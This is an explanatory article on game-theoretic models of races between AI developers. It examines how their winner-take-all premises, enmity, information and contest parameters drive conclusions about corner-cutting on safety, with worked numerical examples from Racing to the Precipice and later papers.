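# Assumed and argued-for premises in winner-take-all models of the AI race

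## What an AI race model is and where its premises come from

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which companies or states choose how fast or how safely to build a powerful AI while their rivals do the same. Researchers have published such models since at least 2013. They usually conclude that a developer competing with rivals chooses less safety than it would without them, in order to get ahead.

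That conclusion now matters outside academic journals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means holding back capability growth so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) addresses the obvious objection that a firm that slows down may only hand the lead to a rival that does not. Race models offer a way to work through that objection with numbers, but their results depend on premises that the modelers chose. A model's conclusion that rivals will cut corners may therefore be partly built into its premises.

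### A race between two labs

A game needs players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time. If they differ, the fast one wins. A careful winner causes no disaster, but a fast winner has a 20% chance of causing one that leaves both labs with nothing. The table gives the average payoffs, A's first.

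| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A fast | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

A does better by being fast whatever B does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if B is careful, and 40 instead of 0 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so both end up fast with 40 each, although each would prefer the 50 it would get if both were careful. Both being fast is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

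If the chance of disaster rises to 60% and everything else stays the same, the 80s become 40s and the 40s become 20s. A lab facing a careful rival now gets 40 from being fast, which is less than the 50 it gets from staying careful. Against a fast rival, being fast is still better, since it yields 20 instead of 0. The game now has two Nash equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both fast, and each lab prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be. This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma.

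Changing one input caused the switch, which comes at a 50% chance of disaster. That figure depends on two other inputs, that a fast lab always beats a careful one and that second place is worth nothing, and the example gives no reason for either.

Published models show the same switch. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) have two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. If the states fear losing control much less than they fear being beaten, racing is the only stable outcome. As their fear of losing control grows, mutual pausing can become stable alongside mutual racing. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar for two firms that can change speed at any moment. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's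 progress lowers them, and safety advances at half the top speed of capability. If the disaster rate is below 0.5 on their scale, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above 1, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. At 0.9, the value they use, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

### Turning a lead into a chance of winning

In the small game a fast lab beats a careful one every time. Most modellers want something less absolute, so they use a contest success function, a formula that turns the players' efforts, performance or arrival dates into chances of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use the logistic version. For two players i and j with performance k_i and k_j,

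P(i wins) = exp(m k_i) / (exp(m k_i) + exp(m k_j)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If one side's performance is 0.6 and the other's is 0.4, the leader wins 55% of the time when m = 1 and 98% of the time when m = 20. When m = 0, performance has no effect, and as m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret a low m as meaning that developing the technology requires searching through many ideas, with luck mattering a lot, and a high m as meaning that the path from research capability to success is clear, for instance because the technology is an iteration of an existing one.

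Only the difference in performance enters the formula, so a lead of 10.6 over 10.4 is worth as much as 0.6 over 0.4. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares this kind of formula with one based on the ratio, which was more common in economics at the time. In the simplest ratio form, 0.6 against 0.4 gives the leader 60%, but 10.6 against 10.4 gives only 50.5%. Choosing between the formulas therefore requires an assumption about whether a lead of fixed size in AI research is worth as much late in the race as early on.

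The same function can use arrival dates instead of performance. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) makes the chance of winning a commercial prize depend on how many months ahead a lab arrives, with a sensitivity of 0.075 per month. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Against two rivals that both arrive a year later, the lab wins 55% of the time, compared with a third in an even race. Gan's contest therefore rewards speed but is far from winner-take-all.

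### What came from patent races

Much of the mathematics in AI race models predates the study of AI races. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each decide once, at the start, how much to spend on research. A firm's spending determines its breakthrough rate, and the first firm to succeed collects a prize while the others get nothing. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the combined breakthrough rate. If one firm had a rate of 0.2 a year and its only rival had a rate of 0.1, the first would win two times in three, and the average wait for a winner would be a little over three years. When more firms enter, each does less research, but the breakthrough comes sooner. Each firm also does more research than would be best for the firms together, because it ignores how its research reduces the others' chances. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure,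 and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) likewise finds that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially optimal level.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, pointed out that these are not properly models of races, since past effort has no effect on a firm's present chances and no firm can pull ahead. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which firms can pull ahead, and showed that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. But in the laboratory experiment reported in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the evidence gave "only limited support to the theory".

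AI race models add to patent race models the possibility of a disaster that harms all rivals. Firms that race too hard in Loury's model waste research money, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm pushed the frontier too far. This gives each firm a selfish reason to hold back that patent racers never had, which is why pacing can be an equilibrium.

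The winner-take-all prize deserves more suspicion than the other premises that AI race models take from patent race models. In a patent race, the patent is a reason to draw a sharp line between first and second place. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) opens with this point. The first to make a patentable discovery wins, and although a patent does not usually stop all imitation, payoffs jump at the date of discovery. The race to build a powerful AI, taken as a whole, has no such patent, so a model that assumes a winner-take-all prize needs another reason for it.

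### Four places a premise can come from

An author can simply assume a premise, take it from historical cases, fit it to a number, or argue for it from features of AI. Asking whether the author would have had to use a different premise if some fact about AI were different helps to tell these apart.

A posited, or stipulated, premise is one that a paper adopts without arguing that it is true. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), which most later AI race models build on, assumes that the first AI will be very powerful and transformative. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's profit grows exponentially with its own capability and shrinks exponentially with its rival's. They chose this form "to simplify the analysis", not because of evidence about the AI business. The choice does limited harm, since they prove one of their main results, that firms can sustain pacing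 exactly when it is more profitable than mutual racing, for a much wider class of profit functions.

Sometimes an author assumes something very close to the behaviour under study. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an idealised development race in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In every round, unsafe development gives the higher payoff, whatever the rival does. At the end, the company that is ahead collects a prize of 100 but risks a setback, with the risk depending on how often it chose unsafe development. The company that finishes behind faces no such penalty, however often it chose unsafe development. The game may reveal a good deal about how people and language models handle a gamble, but the incentive to be unsafe is an assumption built into its rules.

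Emery-Xu and colleagues take several premises from history. They object to earlier models in which every side knows every other side's research capability, citing the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme. They defend the logistic formula by noting that scientists in both programmes said the chance of a rival catching up pushed them to favour performance over safety. These are relevant precedents, but they support premises about AI only as far as AI resembles a secret weapons programme. The scientists' testimony also supports only the looser claim that closeness matters to the people racing, and does not show that the curve is logistic or give a value for m.

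Gan's contest sensitivity is a fitted parameter, a number chosen so that the model reproduces some other number. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research, and Gan imposes the answer, 50%. The fitting is then close to a subtraction:

- At a 50% share, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 8.3% (0.083 on the scale Gan uses), and racing labs still decline to wait.
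- Impatience, together with the fact that each lab counts only its own part of the hazard its speed adds, can explain 0.75% of that.
- The contest has to explain the remaining 7.5% or so. With three labs and a prize worth half the industry's final value, this makes the sensitivity 0.075 per month.

If the sensitivity is half as large, the labs put 8% of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If it is twice as large, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. If customers turned out to switch between AI products more easily than expected, a head start should be worth less, but the 0.075 figure would stay the same until someone changed the imposed 50%. Gan marks inputs as assumed, imposed or fitted in a table, and writes that the contest's share of the gap between the racing labs' incentives and the coordinated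 ones is "set largely by the calibration target".

Some premises pass the test. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model with a deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability internally and rivals being able to see it, because AI firms have models that the public has not seen. The lag would be zero if firms released every model on the day they finished it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the harm from a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human welfare, would fall on winner and loser alike. This claim would be false if a developer could confine the damage to its own site. The same paper simply assumes a "strictly winner-takes-all" payoff, so one model can contain both argued-for and assumed premises.

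Passing the test means only that evidence about AI could count against a premise, so a premise can pass and still be false. Failing the test is not always a fault, because some premises are there to simplify the algebra.

In the grades that follow, a "derived" premise is one that somebody has supported from outside the model, with an argument from stated features of AI such as the ease of copying software. Theorists also use "derive" for proving results inside a model. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, derive from their premises that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their proof is not evidence that the race to build AI is decisive.

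Those grades are an interpretation. None of these papers sorts its premises under the four headings, though Gan comes close, and some premises don't fit neatly under any one heading. Roussel and colleagues justify each of their main variables in writing, but their justification for the capability gap between the two states is a reason to include the variable and gives little information about the gap's size. They also put a racing state's risk of catastrophe at 15%, citing surveys in which between 38% and 51.4% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of comparably bad outcomes. Those answers would presumably shift if AI looked safer, so the 15% figure depends indirectly on facts about AI. But no calculation leads from the surveys to 15% rather than 10% or 25%, and a stricter reader could fairly call the figure posited despite the citation.

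## The 2013 Racing to the Precipice model, step by step

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman released *Racing to the Precipice* in October 2013 as an eight-page technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. A journal version followed in 2016. Roussel and colleagues credit it with the first formal account of a race to the bottom on AI safety. The model's rules are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows that some of its best-known conclusions hold only for certain inputs.

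### The rules

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu). Every value in that range is equally likely, and each team's number is independent of the others. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

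A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Say team A has capability 1.2 and chooses safety 0.8, while team B has capability 0.9 and chooses safety 0.3. A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.6, so the less capable team wins, with an AI that has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. B's average payoff is 0.3. If enmity is 0.5, A's average payoff is half that, 0.15.

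The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, a team can make up for any shortage of capability by giving up a tenth of its safety. If μ is 10, even a team that drops all its precautions can make up for only a tenth of the largest possible capability gap.

Teams have a selfish reason to take some precautions, because winning with an AI that causes a disaster is worth nothing to them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes the cost of precautions as a "penalty term" in a team's performance. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's notes on the book, points out that if precautions were purely a penalty, no team would take any, even without rivals.

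### How much safety each team chooses

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then face the same problem, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider a team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s, and losing to an equally safe rival gives it (1 − e)s, so winning is worth es more than losing. The gain from trimming is therefore εes/μ.
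- If it was going to win anyway, which happens 1/n of the time, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The loss is ε/n.

No team wants to change its safety when these are equal, which happens at

s = μ/(en),

with total safety as the upper limit. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, this gives s = 0.75. If both teams started at total safety, trimming by 0.01 would gain a team about 0.0067 and cost it 0.005, so both would trim. At 0.75 the gain and the loss are both 0.005, and they stop.

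In the next case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. In the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues look for, more capable teams have higher scores. A team therefore wins if all its rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). A weak team hardly ever wins, so it loses very little by cutting its precautions.

There is one complication. More capable teams also choose more safety, which brings the scores closer together than the capabilities are. If safety rises with capability at the rate s′(x), trimming by ε overtakes every rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) higher. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

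es(x)(n − 1)/(1 − s′(x)) = x,

and the solution is a straight line,

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's lead in capability Δ and its safety s_top. To overtake, the second team has to go more than Δ below the leader's safety, so by winning it would get slightly less than s_top − Δ. By letting the leader win it gets (1 − e)s_top. Overtaking is worth it only if s_top is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

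s_top = Δ/e,

or total safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI is 30% safe at e = 1 and 60% safe at e = 0.5.

The leader cannot choose a higher safety level without losing its lead, because the second team's score is just below its own. For the scores to be that close, the second team's safety level must be (1 − e) times the leader's, so at e = 1 the second team takes no precautions.

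### What information does to the risk

To get the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams with e = 1, their formulas give:

| Chance of disaster | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The middle figure in the top row is easy to check. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, and the winner's safety is half its capability, so its safety averages 0.5. With public information, the average lead is also 0.5, but any lead beyond 1 adds no safety, which raises the risk slightly, to 0.52.

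In both rows, most of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning about rivals adds 2 percentage points at μ = 1.5 and 8 at μ = 2. This makes the result harder to use, since a regulator can hardly prevent a company from knowing its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues accept that control over what teams know is likely to be limited.

In the model, teams knowing more about each other's capabilities sometimes lowers the risk, although "Racing to the Precipice" states in its abstract that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. If two teams have enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 0.78 when each knows only its own capability and 0.67 when everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues say in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are both low. It follows from the model's formulas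 that, for any enmity below 1, public information is safer than private information whenever μ is no greater than e. At e = 0.5, public information remains safer until μ reaches about 1.67.

"Racing to the Precipice" also states that private information is safer than public information at maximal enmity. By the paper's formulas, that is true only when μ is above 1. When μ is 1 or less, the two risks are the same.

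Racing to the Precipice attributes the switch to a difference in which teams take risks. When information is private, only weak teams cut corners, so a dangerous winner requires all n teams to be weak, and the probability of that shrinks like 1/μ^n as μ grows. When information is public, the winner cuts corners if the runner-up is close, and the probability of that shrinks only like 1/μ. Private information is therefore much safer at high μ. Throughout the model, total ignorance is never more dangerous than either alternative. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in races where small leads are highly decisive.

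### What enmity does

The no-information formula shows the effect of enmity (e) most directly, since safety is inversely proportional to e. With five teams and μ = 1.5, the chance of disaster is 70% at e = 1 and 40% at e = 0.5. It is zero at e = 0.3, because teams choose total safety when enmity is at or below μ/n.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that reducing enmity always reduces the risk, and they suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs", they write. How much friendliness helps depends a great deal on what the teams know, however. These are the chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 0.5:

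| Enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

When teams know only their own capability, cutting enmity by 90% barely reduces the risk, which stays above two-thirds for any enmity greater than zero. The cuts in safety start with the weakest teams. A team with almost no capability is very unlikely to win, so it loses almost nothing by dropping its precautions, and even slight enmity is reason enough to do so. Slightly stronger teams then have to reduce their own safety to stay ahead, as do the teams above them. At zero enmity, no team has a reason to start, and total safety is an equilibrium.

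Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the enmity parameter to study windfall clauses, under which AI firms promise in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose e = 1, the firms pledge half, and each firm values a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar it keeps. A successful winner then gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the loser gets 0.4 instead of nothing. The gap between them is 0.5, or 56% of the winner's payoff. Only the ratio of the payoffs affects how much safety the firms choose, so they behave as if enmity were 0.56. At μ = 1.5 with public information, the chance of disaster falls from 52% to 32%.

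The term "enmity" can mislead because the ratio depends as much on how bad the disaster is as on how hostile the teams are. Bova and colleagues explain that e = 0.4 means a firm regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. A team could badly want to win and still have low enmity if it thought a disaster would be far worse than losing.

In the 2013 model, a catastrophe already counts as worse than geopolitical defeat whenever enmity is below 1, although Roussel and colleagues say that their own model goes further by allowing for this. Suppose a state values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. Rescaling these values so that a catastrophe is 0 and a safe win is 1 gives an enmity of 1/(1 + C). Enmity is therefore 0.5 if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 0.1 if it is nine times as bad.

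The figures for e = 1, which Armstrong and colleagues plot first, describe teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. Much lower values of e fit the view that the catastrophe would be human extinction and that coming second would be survivable. Armstrong and colleagues also plot e = 0.5, but they do not argue for any particular value.

### The reasons given for the premises

Armstrong and colleagues open by citing I. J. Good and David Chalmers for the claim that the first true AIs are likely to be extremely powerful, and Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky for the claim that such AIs could be dangerous. These are arguments about AI, so by the standard set out earlier, the paper argues for the power of the first AI and doesn't just assume it. But these arguments don't establish the size of the prize, because an extremely powerful AI could still leave plenty for whoever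 builds the next one.

"Racing to the Precipice" then says that it "won't go that far" and will "simply assume" a definite probability of disaster that rises as a team skimps on precautions. The paper openly stipulates this premise. But the other half of the trade-off, that precautions lower a team's chance of winning, enters through the minus sign in c − s, without an argument.

Bostrom described two ways a team in a close race might have to choose between safety and its lead in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, four years after the 2013 model. A control method might need six more months of work after the rest of the AI is ready, or a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. He didn't try to estimate how likely these possibilities were. Miles Brundage, whose comments on Bostrom's book appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought that safety and capability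 might instead support each other, for example if customers reward ethical companies.

The no-information case assumes that a team doesn't know its own capability. This is more plausible than it sounds because, as Armstrong and colleagues write in a footnote, AI researchers know what resources and knowledge they have but not how hard AI is or which routes are most likely to lead to it. That defence relies on a feature of AI research that can change. Once developers have a good idea of which route works and how far along it they are, the no-information case, the safest of the three, no longer describes them.

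"Racing to the Precipice" gives a reason for expecting teams to end up at the model's equilibrium. Each team might reduce its safety a little, see the others do the same, and reduce it a little more. The paper gives no reason for making every level of capability equally likely, treating the teams' capabilities as independent, or giving all teams the same enmity.

### Premises that are easier to miss

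Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit. The choice of rate is harmless, because changing it has the same effect as changing μ. If a unit of safety lowered the score by only half a unit, a race with μ = 1.5 would behave like one with μ = 3. For two teams at e = 1, the three risks would drop from 0.25, 0.50 and 0.52 to 0, 0.15 and 0.30. The assumption that matters is that extra safety always lowers the score, and always at the same rate. In reality, the first precautions might barely lower it, while the last ones might lower it drastically.

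The parameter μ therefore measures both how little safety precautions slow a team, relative to the effect of capability, and how widely the teams' capabilities vary. In reality, one could change without the other. Bostrom, for instance, argues that publishing algorithms and code would make developers' capabilities more equal. In the model that means a lower μ and more danger, even if safety precautions slow teams no more than before.

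The model also assumes that any team willing to slow down enough can eliminate the risk of disaster. The zero in the first table depends on this assumption. If the best known precautions left a 10% chance of disaster, no amount of ignorance or goodwill among the teams could bring the risk below 10%.

The highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) calls this an extreme assumption, since luck and many separate decisions affect who wins a real technology race. The public-information result depends especially heavily on this assumption. The leader keeps its safety level from exceeding Δ/e only because a rival that scores even slightly higher is certain to win.

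Emery and colleagues say the same of another premise, that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* does defend this one briefly, also in a footnote, on the grounds that a careless team that gets a disastrous AI first has by definition won. That defence covers only the first AI to be finished. In the public case with e = 1, any leader whose lead is less than 1 has a runner-up close behind that takes no precautions. If the runner-up went on to finish its AI, a disaster would be certain under the model's own rule.

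All teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, so no team can react to a near miss, punish a rival for cutting corners, or keep an agreement going by threatening to end it. Teams also gain nothing by waiting, because each one simply picks its safety level. In Gan's model, by contrast, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that makes AI at every later level of capability less dangerous, and the stock can grow even while capability research is on hold.

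Finally, Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed, saying only that it is beyond the paper's scope. Leaving it out makes the model less alarming. With two teams, μ = 1.5 and no information, raising enmity (e) from 1 to 2 would increase the chance of disaster from 25% to 62.5%.

*Racing to the Precipice* acknowledges that its model is simplified and lists several possible refinements: uncertain information about capability, different enmities between different teams, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a process that unfolds over time. It nevertheless maintains that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". The abstract of the journal version ends by saying that the results point to ways of making AI safer if they persist in more realistic models. Brundage similarly thought the version in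 Bostrom's book was probably most valuable for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

### Which premise each conclusion needs

Teams in the model cut corners if there is some enmity between them, safety slows them down, and μ, the importance of capability, is low enough for a cut to be worth making. Without enmity, total safety is an equilibrium in all three information cases. If safety didn't slow teams down, every team would choose total safety. The conclusion that risk falls as capability becomes more important is close to a restatement of the model's rules, because a high μ means that a team gains little by skimping on safety.

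The conclusion about the number of teams is much more fragile. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams always increase the danger in the no-information and public-information cases, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge. But they also report an exception in the private-information case. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

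In the other two cases, the result depends on the assumption that every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely. In the no-information calculation, adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so its own corner-cutting does it less expected harm. A small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. This increase stays the same only because every capability is assumed to be equally likely.

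Suppose instead that capabilities follow an exponential distribution, in which most teams are weak and a few are far ahead. Cutting safety by ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/(n × average capability). Because n now appears in both the gain and the loss, it cancels out, and safety equals the average capability divided by e for any number of teams. If e = 1 and the average capability is 0.75, the same average as when μ = 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% with either two teams or five. With the even spread, it rises from 25% with two teams to 70% with five.

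The same thing happens in the public case. With a uniform distribution of capability, the leader's average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. With an exponential distribution, the average lead and the risk stay the same. In this model, then, whether merging AI projects makes the race safer depends on how capability is distributed among developers, and the 2013 paper contains no evidence about that.

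## How much of the result comes from the winner-take-all prize

The phrase "winner-take-all" covers three assumptions. The first is that the race has a single finish line, after which nothing the loser does matters. The second is that a small lead determines who crosses it first. The third is that losing is much worse than winning. A modeller can change any one of these and keep the other two, and the effect on corner-cutting is quite different depending on which one changes.

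The 2013 model makes the first two assumptions and leaves the third adjustable, because its enmity parameter sets how bad losing is. The development race in *Humans Are More Diverse* makes all three assumptions. A safe round adds 1 to a company's progress and an unsafe round adds 1.5. The companies split the prize only if they are exactly tied at the end. A company level with its rival can therefore double its share with one extra unsafe round, before counting the risk of a setback.

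### Changing one assumption at a time

The first game between two labs had a prize of 100 and a 20% chance of disaster if a fast lab won. A fast lab always beat a careful one, so a lab facing a careful rival averaged 80 by being fast instead of 50 by being careful, and both labs ended up fast.

Suppose a fast lab beats a careful one only 55% of the time. Against a careful rival, being fast now averages 44 (55% of 80), less than the 50 from being careful. Against a fast rival, being careful averages 45 and being fast averages 40. Each lab therefore prefers to be careful whatever the other does, even though the prize is unchanged.

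If a fast lab is again certain to beat a careful one, but second place is worth 70, two careful labs average 85 each and a lone fast lab gets 80, so neither has a reason to speed up. But if the rival is fast, being careful averages 56 and being fast averages 68. There are now two equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both fast. Raising the value of second place further never removes the fast equilibrium as long as winning is still worth more than losing, because a lab that slows down when its rival is fast anyway gives up its chance of winning without making the world any safer.

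The result also depends on the race having an end. Suppose the labs compete over ten successive products worth 10 each, and a disaster at any point ends the whole series. Two careful labs average 50 each. A lab that is fast on the first product and careful afterwards wins that product for certain and expects 45 from the other nine, but it has a 20% chance of losing everything. Its average is 44, so being fast early leaves it worse off. On the last product there are no later products to lose, and being fast averages 8 instead of 5. The temptation to race therefore comes back as a known end approaches. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such end, since its firms earn profits for as long as no disaster happens.

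In a forum comment, Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, describes competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a player's chance of winning rises when it invests more and its rival doesn't. The slope is flat if the contest is a lottery or if one side is too far ahead for effort to matter. It can be steep when the players are nearly even. The steepness of this slope is the second assumption, and it is separate from the size of the prize, because even a huge prize creates no pressure to cut corners if cutting them doesn't help to win it.

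The prize puts pressure on firms through the gap between winning and losing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle every kind of problem people can. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still be rational for a firm if it expects a rival's success to be worse for it.

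Some models that look winner-take-all can also describe a shared market. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) treats the output of a contest success function as the fraction of the value that each player receives, with winner-take-all as a special case. AI race models usually treat the same output as the probability of getting everything. A lab that cares only about its average payoff values a 55% chance of 100 the same as a guaranteed 55, so it behaves the same way under both readings. How harsh such a model is depends on how fast the fraction changes with a lead.

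### When everyone pays and only one team enters

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, start from a prize of 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else. Their model, which they published in a journal in 2020, is an all-pay contest, meaning that losers don't get back what they spent. If teams i and j invest x_i and x_j, team i wins with probability

a_i x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j).

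Here a_i is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b_i measures how hard the problem is for the team. If b_i is above zero, there is a chance that nobody succeeds, even when a team has no rival. Each unit of investment costs the team c_i.

Teams in this model maximise their chance of winning, on the condition that they don't lose money on average. A team breaks even when b_i plus the total investment of both teams equals a_i/c_i. It is therefore willing to keep investing until the total reaches

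ρ_i = a_i/c_i − b_i.

The team with the higher ρ can push the total beyond the point where the other team could break even, so the other team stays out. With more than two teams, only the most competitive takes part, and several can take part only if they are equally competitive. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams are ever likely to compete for AGI.

Suppose both teams have a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and each unit of investment costs the first team 1 and the second team 1.25. Then ρ is 0.3 for the first team and 0.22 for the second. The first team invests 0.3 and wins with probability 30%, so on average it gets back exactly what it spends.

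This lopsided result comes from the teams' goals rather than the prize, which is winner-take-all in every case. Naudé and Dimitri show that if the stronger team maximises profit instead, it invests less and can leave room for the weaker one. With these numbers, it invests 0.064, while its higher-cost rival invests 0.156 and becomes more likely to win, by about 20% to 8%. If both maximise profit, both still enter, investing about 0.094 and 0.055. The prediction of a nearly empty race depends on the stipulated premise that teams are willing to spend the whole expected prize on winning it.

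Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize for an AI that is useful but not dominant. If this prize is worth 0.25 and a team's highest possible chance of winning it without the main prize is 0.4, investment becomes more attractive, as if a had risen from 0.4 to 0.5. The first team now invests 0.4, and its chance of finding the dominant AGI rises from 30% to 32%. The intermediate prize therefore brings AGI closer, which Naudé and Dimitri say makes public control more urgent.

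They nonetheless suggest that governments could offer intermediate prizes, hoping that more investment will mean better AGI, and tax more dangerous AGI at a higher rate. With the numbers above, a 75% tax on the main prize would stop the first team from investing at all. The model supports the claims about how much teams spend, but it has no variable for safety, so it doesn't show that higher spending leads to safer AGI. That is an additional assumption.

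### Sharing the prize with the losers

An intermediate prize makes teams try harder because they have to invest to get it. A benefit that also reaches the losers has the opposite effect because it makes winning less important. The windfall clause in Bova and colleagues' model works this way, since the losers also value the winner's donations. The clause does not change the finish line or the decisive lead of the 2013 model.

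If firms pledge everything, they no longer care who wins, so they have no reason to cut corners and the model's risk of disaster falls to zero. Whether they would agree depends on how much they value the donations. For example, suppose two firms with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5 choose a clause before they know their capabilities, then race with everything public. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's average payoff is 0.58, where 1 is the value of winning safely. With a full pledge, each firm is certain to get whatever the donated prize is worth to it, so it gains by signing if it values a donated dollar at more than 58 cents.

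At an enmity of 1, the average payoff without a clause falls to 0.29, so 29 cents is enough to get firms to sign. The worse the race would be, the easier it is to get them to agree. This follows partly from the 2013 model's assumption that any firm can reach total safety by slowing down. If some risk remained however careful the winner was, the clause would be worth less to the firms.

A firm that knows it is ahead may still want to sign a pledge to donate part of the prize. Suppose the leader can keep its lead only if its safety level is no higher than 0.3, and it values a donated dollar at 80 cents. A pledge of about 74% would let it take full precautions. It would then get the equivalent of 85% of the prize for certain, instead of a 30% chance of the whole prize.

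The clause is meant to shrink the prize, but it takes effect only if everyone signs, and the winner then has to keep its promise. Bova and colleagues recognise that a firm with such enormous profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, which would undermine the agreement.

### When it pays to let the rival go first

Being first is sometimes a disadvantage. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each decide whether to deploy an AI product now or test it and deploy later. An unsafe product causes harm as soon as a firm deploys it, and the firm is liable for part of the cost. If only one firm deploys early and its product is safe, it later keeps a share k of the market, between half and all of it. The parameter k therefore sets how much of the prize the first firm gets.

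The effect of k is easiest to see when tests are perfect and the two products are either both safe or both unsafe. In this example, they have a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the liability equals the profit from a safe product, which is 1 per period for the whole market. A firm that deploys early to the whole market then loses 0.1 on average in the first period. The table gives a firm's average profit over both periods.

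| First mover's later share | Both wait | Deploys alone | Waits while rival deploys | Both deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.225 | 0.148 | 0.203 | 0.175 |
| 65% | 0.225 | 0.193 | 0.158 | 0.175 |
| 80% | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
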